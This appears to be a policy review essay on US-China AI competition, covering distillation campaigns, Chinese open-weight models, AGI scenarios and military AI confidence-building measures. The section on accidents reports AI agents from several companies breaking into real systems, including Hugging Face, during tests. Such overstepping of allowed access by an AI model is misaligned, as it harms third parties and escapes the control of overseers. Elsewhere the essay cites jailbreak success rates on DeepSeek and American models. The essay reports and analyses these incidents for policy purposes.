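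Most of Remler's six recommendations are therefore ways to learn more about Chinese AI. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and a report on China's AI industry twice a year. The government's cybersecurity agency would issue alerts, companies that host Chinese models would get testing guidelines, and the national laboratories would run classified tests. Officials from nine allies, including Taiwan, would meet monthly with the State Department. Remler wants this group dissolved if it has no measurable results after a year, whereas the alliance Rasser proposed in 2020 would have needed consensus to act.

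If absolute risk is judged by what a model can do, the more capable American models need at least as much scrutiny as Chinese ones, an implication Remler doesn't pursue. He does say that American developers already publish extensive documentation and work under the rule of law, while no Chinese company can refuse the party. That is a good answer on espionage and censorship but a poor one on criminals who download open-weight models. Remler himself writes that anyone can cheaply strip out even strong safeguards, and this works on American open-weight models too.

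### Adversarial distillation

Remler attributes part of China's progress to adversarial distillation. In CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), he and Ben Hayum collected what American companies had disclosed about it. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Senate testimony by Toner (2026), they used more than 24,000 accounts. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Remler and Hayum write that each company's share would exceed DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data, an estimated 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". If the tokens were divided equally, each share would be about 8 to 21 times as large as that data, which is a big difference but smaller than "orders of magnitude"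 suggests.

It is unclear how much this copying helped. Remler and Hayum admit that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding, where copying may be easiest, but a company short of resources would also train those skills first. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the scale of the campaigns shows that distillation is valuable to Chinese labs, but the public record doesn't show how central it is to any one of them.

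Remler and Hayum want American companies to share warning signs of these campaigns, and the government to issue guidance confirming that this is legal. They want the National Security Agency to help identify who is behind the campaigns. They also want Washington to sanction the resellers that provide disguised access to American models, and the Treasury to cut Chinese developers off from the American financial system if they continue the campaigns anyway.

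Pooling warning signs makes sense even if distillation matters only moderately. Financial sanctions on a whole AI company are harder to justify without knowing what it gained from distillation. Toner notes that the American companies treated the activity as a breach of their terms of service. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, a War on the Rocks article, Fedasiuk (2026) would punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself, since much of the AI industry uses it. Remler and Hayum take a similar position, because their definition also depends on unauthorized access.

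### What to do about Chinese open-weight models

Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025, according to *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than its rivals. The White House reportedly considered banning Chinese models outright.

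A coalition of technology companies defended open weights in a public letter that month. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, they argued that closed models can also leak or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models let many researchers look for flaws. Businesses also want them for more ordinary reasons, such as cost and control, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports. But the letter only partly addresses the administration's objection, which is to where these models come from and not to open weights as such, as an analyst named McGuire points out in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

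Remler also opposes a ban, for now. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published that August, he argues that Washington can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary. He grants that a company running a Chinese model on its own hardware sends no data to China. But the model still repeats party positions and is easier to hijack. It is less clear whether users can train these faults out, and in *Red Lines* he listed the persistence of the political bias as a question for further research.

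His alternative starts with testing. CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models since January 2025, and found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Remler recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results sat in the Commerce Department for months. The American and British governments tested Kimi K3 together and published the results within days. The next step would be voluntary standards that any model, Chinese or American, could meet. Cloud companies would adopt them first and federal buyers later. Finally, the Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting certain models. It could name specific developers, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024, or cover a whole technology, as it did with Chinese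 connected cars in 2025.

The plan is sensible, but its parts conflict. Remler writes that a Chinese model that met the standards would count as safe. But the Kaspersky ban was based on Russian control of the company, regardless of how well the software worked, and Remler wants Washington to weaken China's AI developers whatever the tests find. A Chinese company would therefore have little reason to make its model pass. A rival proposal, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, avoids this problem by making market access for every model, including American ones, depend on tests for cyber, bioweapon and loss-of-control risks. Remler would leave testing voluntary for American developers.

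### If China built AGI

Jacob Stokes considers a more distant danger, AGI, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. He adds that building AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance. A government would have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives and turn the results into wealth or influence, and sometimes it would fail.

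Stokes describes five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: faster economic growth, control over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. Unlike the other four, loss of control could hurt the country that develops AGI first.

Despite this caution, some of his recommendations are drastic. He wants Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. This makes more sense given that he is asking what would follow if AGI were imminent or already existed, not predicting that it will arrive. Still, if Beijing learned of such a rehearsal, it might well start to treat AGI as the prize, which Stokes says it doesn't do now.

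### Are accidents likelier in China?

The first real evidence on Drexel's original claim came from American companies in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done similar things. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026), a commentary from the London institute Chatham House, treated what a model had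 done as more important than that week's argument between Washington and Beijing over whose models to use.

This fits Drexel and Kelley's 2023 concession, which roughly implied that the country with the most capable agents has the most chances to lose control of them. It doesn't show that Chinese labs are more careful, because they may run fewer such tests or may have kept similar incidents quiet. Drexel and Kelley would expect them to hide incidents, which makes their theory hard to check, since a lack of public reports could mean either that nothing went wrong or that the labs concealed it.

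The aftermath fits their argument better. OpenAI's break-in led to a published outside investigation and, in November, a lawsuit by California, as the Los Angeles Times reported. A Chinese province seems unlikely to sue DeepSeek over a similar incident.

Chinese attitudes toward AI safety have also changed since Drexel and Kelley wrote. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, a 2023 conversation with Joe Webster, Drexel described Chinese writers on AI safety as "somewhat peripheral", and Kelley wondered whether Beijing's support for international standards was just for show. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later reported a significant shift in how Chinese AI circles discussed safety, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a new Chinese AI safety association. The association gives a platform to a former vice foreign minister, China's only Turing Award winner and an adviser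 to the State Council, none of whom is peripheral, although its exact relationship with the government is unclear. In June 2026 the state-run Global Times (2026) published a scholar's warning about a "Chernobyl moment" in AI, with a call for standardized safety reports and third-party testing.

None of this reveals much about what happens inside Chinese labs. For now, China seems more likely than the United States to hide an accident and handle it badly, though the United States seems at least as likely to have one.

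### The case for joint safety work

Knight and Singer draw a different conclusion from much the same test results as Remler. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, they cite CAISI's finding on malicious instructions and add that standard methods of bypassing safeguards worked 94 percent of the time on DeepSeek's updated R1 and 8 percent of the time on comparable American models. Since a dangerous model from either country could cause harm anywhere, they want the two countries to cooperate on testing methods without sharing all their findings. Experts could discuss how to organize red teams, which attack a model to expose its weaknesses, or how to run laboratory studies with harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. They could also compare the filters that developers put around a finished model. Anything requiring access to a model's inner workings would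 be off-limits.

Like Drexel and Kelley, Knight and Singer use the example of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. Drexel and Kelley stress that the government turned against him only after an international outcry, and that he later went back to research under new laws with loopholes. Knight and Singer stress that China outlawed such unauthorized editing, required central approval for human gene-editing research and set up a national ethics committee. Both accounts may be right, because Knight and Singer claim only that the rules improved on paper. In both, foreign pressure seems to have led the Chinese government to act.

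A 2022 commentary on the CNAS website also urged the United States and China to act together against AI accidents. Remler now calls this position "willfully ignorant" of how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI safety as an instrument of power. Drexel considers bilateral red-teaming exchanges idealistic and doesn't expect them to matter. But Remler's criticism doesn't address whatever merits cooperation has "on narrow technical questions", which is nearly all that Knight and Singer propose.

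A bigger difficulty for Knight and Singer is that, by their own account, China lacks the technical infrastructure to measure catastrophic risks, so American experts would probably teach more than they learned. Teaching could still be worthwhile. Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax restored their models' refusals of harmful biology questions after outsiders published the scores, which suggests that Chinese developers respond to measurement even without negotiations.

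## Should Washington talk to Beijing about military AI, and about what?

Scharre wants the two governments to talk because they could start a war, or make one much worse, without intending to. He laid out this problem in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), which argued that military competition in AI was dangerous even though the popular idea of an "AI arms race" was wrong.

Scharre took his definition of an arms race from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 described it as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth has to come from the rivalry and not from domestic politics. The countries also have to be roughly comparable in strength, with foreign and defense policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth in defense spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and arms race growth at more than 10 percent,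 sometimes as much as 25. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the other conditions, but he thought spending on military AI was far too small. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

The arithmetic supports Scharre for that year. For AI alone to raise growth in a $700 billion budget from 5 percent to 10 percent, the Pentagon would have had to spend another $35 billion on it, which would have meant spending eight times as much on AI as the year before. But the definition requires at least two countries, and Scharre gave no figure for China. A number from 2020 also isn't enough to establish whether there is an arms race in 2026.

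Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to make itself safer make other countries less safe. His main example is speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do if its rivals handed decisions to machines that "are able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad". Each military might automate more just to keep up, until combat moved too fast for officers to follow and political leaders couldn't stop a war they wanted to end. Automated trading has helped cause sudden stock market crashes, and regulators responded with automatic trading halts. Nobody can impose a halt on two rival militaries, so they would have to agree on one themselves.

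Scharre also worries that fear of falling behind will lead militaries to skip tests. His best-documented case is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the program wasn't racing a foreign rival, and its manager blamed a funding deadline. The case is good evidence that a military will cut tests under pressure, but it doesn't show that competition with China would create that pressure.

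The Pentagon could carry out most of the remedies in the 2021 article alone, such as testing its systems properly, telling other countries how it tests them, and no longer talking about an arms race. Scharre's more recent call for the US military to adopt AI faster is compatible with careful testing, because procurement can be slow even when testing isn't careful. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, and the program still took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment.

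### Why AI is hard to control by treaty

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Megan Lamberth, a former CNAS associate fellow, and Scharre, examines past arms control for lessons about AI. They found that countries mostly give up weapons that seem horrible and aren't very useful. Most governments have renounced chemical weapons, for example, but nuclear disarmament remains out of reach because nuclear weapons are so valuable to the countries that have them.

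An agreement also has to be workable, with clear rules, few essential members, some way to check compliance, and armed forces that are able to obey it. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A rule that a machine might break by accident would be similarly fragile.

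AI does badly on most of these tests. Militaries expect it to be very valuable, it has countless civilian uses, and nobody knows yet which military uses will matter most. The hardest problem is checking compliance, because a weapon with advanced software can look exactly like one without it. Lamberth and Scharre consider four approaches:

| What a rival would check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
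| Software | Inspectors examine a weapon's code | The owner can update the code after they leave |
| Physical features | A ban on all small armed drones, however smart | It also bans drones that nobody worries about |
| Outward behavior | Rules for how autonomous ships pass other ships | It can't cover hidden uses, such as AI in nuclear command |
| Compute | Limits on access to advanced chips | It does little once a trained model leaks |

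Inspectors could get around the update problem by monitoring a weapon's software continuously, but then a routine update just before a crisis might set off an alert and convince the other side that its rival was cheating.

The authors put the most effort into compute, but that part has aged worst because, like *Four Battlegrounds*, it relied on the hope that chip controls would keep China from the AI frontier. Export controls may be good policy, but they are also imposed by one country on another, so Beijing has no reason to treat them as a shared restraint.

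Outward behavior is therefore the most promising subject for an actual agreement. Lamberth and Scharre thought rules for autonomous vessels were an especially good place to start because they would be fairly uncontroversial and could get the two countries used to cooperating. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous maneuvers by their navies and set up regular consultations.

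### A collision in disputed waters

Scharre had explored this idea two years earlier with the political scientist Michael Horowitz in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They described a range of confidence-building measures, steps short of a treaty that lower the risk of accidental conflict, such as sharing information or agreeing on signals. They presented these as ideas for study and didn't specifically recommend any of them.

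The measures could help if, for example, an American and a Chinese vessel, both steering themselves, collided at night near a disputed reef and the Chinese one sank. Beijing would have to consider whether an American officer had ordered the collision, the software had followed its instructions in a situation its programmers didn't foresee, or the software had malfunctioned. Investigators would have no captain to question, and the best evidence would be code that Washington wouldn't want to share. If the American vessel had lost its radio link, even its own commanders might not know what happened. Chinese officers with other ships nearby would have to decide quickly how to respond, and they might well assume the worst.

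Rules about passing distances and right of way would let both sides check their radar tracks for violations. If the American vessel kept to the rules and the Chinese one turned across its path, an American attack would look much less likely. If the American vessel broke the rules, Beijing would know who was at fault, but not whether the violation was deliberate.

The vessels could also carry lights or broadcast a radio signal to show that they were steering themselves. Chinese officers would then have less reason to think that someone had given an order to ram. But a navy could exploit this by displaying the signal on a ship under remote control. Horowitz and Scharre warn that markings help only if countries have strong reasons to use them honestly, and that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be worse than none.

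If the two governments had agreed to keep autonomous vessels away from the reef, the American vessel would have broken the agreement just by being there. Such an agreement is probably the hardest measure to get, because collisions are most dangerous where countries dispute territory, and staying away can look like giving up a claim.

Openness about testing would presumably prevent some accidents, but it would also make the remaining ones look more suspicious. If the US Navy had shown that it tested its vessels thoroughly, Beijing would find it harder to believe that a collision was due to a malfunction.

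A hotline between the two militaries would let American officers explain within minutes that an incident at sea was an accident. An attacker would say the same, so the explanation alone might not persuade anyone. The Americans could support it by pulling back their other vessels, a move Chinese radar would detect. The hotline would help only if someone answered, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

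Finally, both countries could declare that their autonomous vessels would fire only if fired upon. Of these measures, this one depends least on guessing correctly, because even if both sides misread the collision, the vessels would not start shooting on their own.

An early sign of Chinese interest came in 2020, when Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, argued for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example. Specialists from several countries were already discussing the subject in Track 2 dialogues, which are talks between unofficial experts rather than governments. Horowitz and Scharre consider these talks low-risk because they commit nobody to anything, which also limits how much they can achieve.

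### What the governments have agreed

In 2024, after a year of diplomacy, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It was their first agreement on military AI. Horowitz and Scharre had discussed a similar pledge in 2021 and expected little harm from cheating, because most countries would sign only if they already planned to keep humans in control. The Biden-Xi agreement probably changed little for the same reason.

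The idea carries some risk. A government that fears an attack could kill its leaders might want a system that retaliates automatically. Without one, it might be more tempted to launch early on a warning that could be false.

In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Stokes and Remler proposed that Donald Trump use his May 2026 meeting with Xi in Beijing to reaffirm the nuclear pledge, have experts work out what it means in practice, and extend the talks to conventional weapons. They called military AI "the most tractable issue" because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. Other subjects seemed harder to them because distrust over COVID-19 and China's surveillance of dissidents would complicate talks about the misuse of AI, and each country wants its own companies to win the commercial contest. This helps explain why Remler favors these talks despite being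 scornful of broader cooperation with Beijing on AI safety. Drexel had been less hopeful about agreeing on norms of conflict.

The two governments started instead with AI incidents. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about such incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Leaving them out made sense if the goal was a quick agreement, since the two sides did not have to settle their biggest dispute first. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, reports that Xi spoke of continuing a dialogue, so some official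 exchange had apparently begun before the visit.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Seven weeks later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

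If AI agents like the ones that broke out of American companies' tests that summer got into a Chinese company's network, a prompt warning could keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an American cyberattack. But the warning would also embarrass Washington and might reveal which safeguards had failed. Unless the two sides agree in advance on what they must report, officials will be tempted to wait and hope that nobody notices. It is also unclear whether a collision between two drone ships would count as an AI incident or be left to the military.

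Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue in a speech on November 10, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Knight and Singer had proposed something similar, and it has little to do with weapons. So the two governments first made progress on a different subject from the one Stokes and Remler considered easiest.

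Military AI did come up when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him in partly narrower terms, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

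By Lamberth and Scharre's standards, this is a weak agreement. It needs only two countries, which helps, but "major" could mean almost anything, and neither country can see how the other makes military decisions. If humans had to take part in every decision, the rule would conflict with the automated defenses that already protect some ships and bases from incoming missiles. If it covered only major operations, it wouldn't apply to the drone vessels near the reef, where an unintended crisis seems more likely to begin. It could still be a basis for more detailed talks. Trump showed little interest in going beyond such bilateral understandings, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a clear split between the two leaders on wider rules.

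### Would Beijing keep its word?

The most common objection is that China breaks its promises. Stokes and Remler themselves call its record poor, citing a 2015 cybersecurity agreement. Horowitz and Scharre note that incidents at sea and in the air continued after the United States and China signed agreements in 1998 and 2014 to prevent them.

This is a serious problem, but continued incidents don't prove that the agreements were useless, because there might have been more without them. The agreements covering the border between China and India are a more encouraging example. They failed to prevent fighting in 2020, but soldiers on both sides generally avoided using firearms, as the agreements required, which probably reduced deaths. An agreement on autonomous vessels could likewise be worthwhile if collisions still happened but fewer led to shooting.

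The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises talking to Beijing but signing nothing. The history that Lamberth and Scharre review offers some support for this. They found that an agreement's success depended on whether each side expected the other to retaliate in kind, and that being legally binding made little difference. One study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 found that countries rarely showed restraint unless their opponents did too. But rules of the road for autonomous vessels have to be written down so that both navies know what they are. Washington could follow R Street's advice when it discusses nuclear command or the testing of models, but for autonomous vessels it needs at least a shared text, which doesn't have to be a treaty.

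Another worry is that an agreement would constrain only the United States. Democracies are more likely to comply with what they sign, partly because their bureaucracies check compliance. Stokes and Remler reply that Washington already has a policy on the responsible use of military AI, so it could promote those principles without giving up any capabilities. This argument should reassure Americans but gives Beijing little reason to agree. In November 2025 Stokes, Scharre and their colleague Wallin described setting standards for military AI as a way to compete with China, which probably helps the idea win support in Washington but makes Beijing less likely to accept it.

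Rules about visible behavior are the best answer to this objection. If Chinese vessels ignored them, the US Navy would see it and could stop following them too. A pledge about what happens inside a command center lacks this protection because the Navy couldn't see violations.

Exchanging testing methods could make Chinese drones less likely to cause an accident, but also more effective in a war. Horowitz and Scharre don't decide which danger is greater, but they suggest that countries could describe how they organize their testing without revealing technical details. That seems reasonable for weapons. Knight and Singer's case for sharing more is stronger for civilian models, and Singer thinks this kind of cooperation can go ahead without a grand bargain between the two governments.
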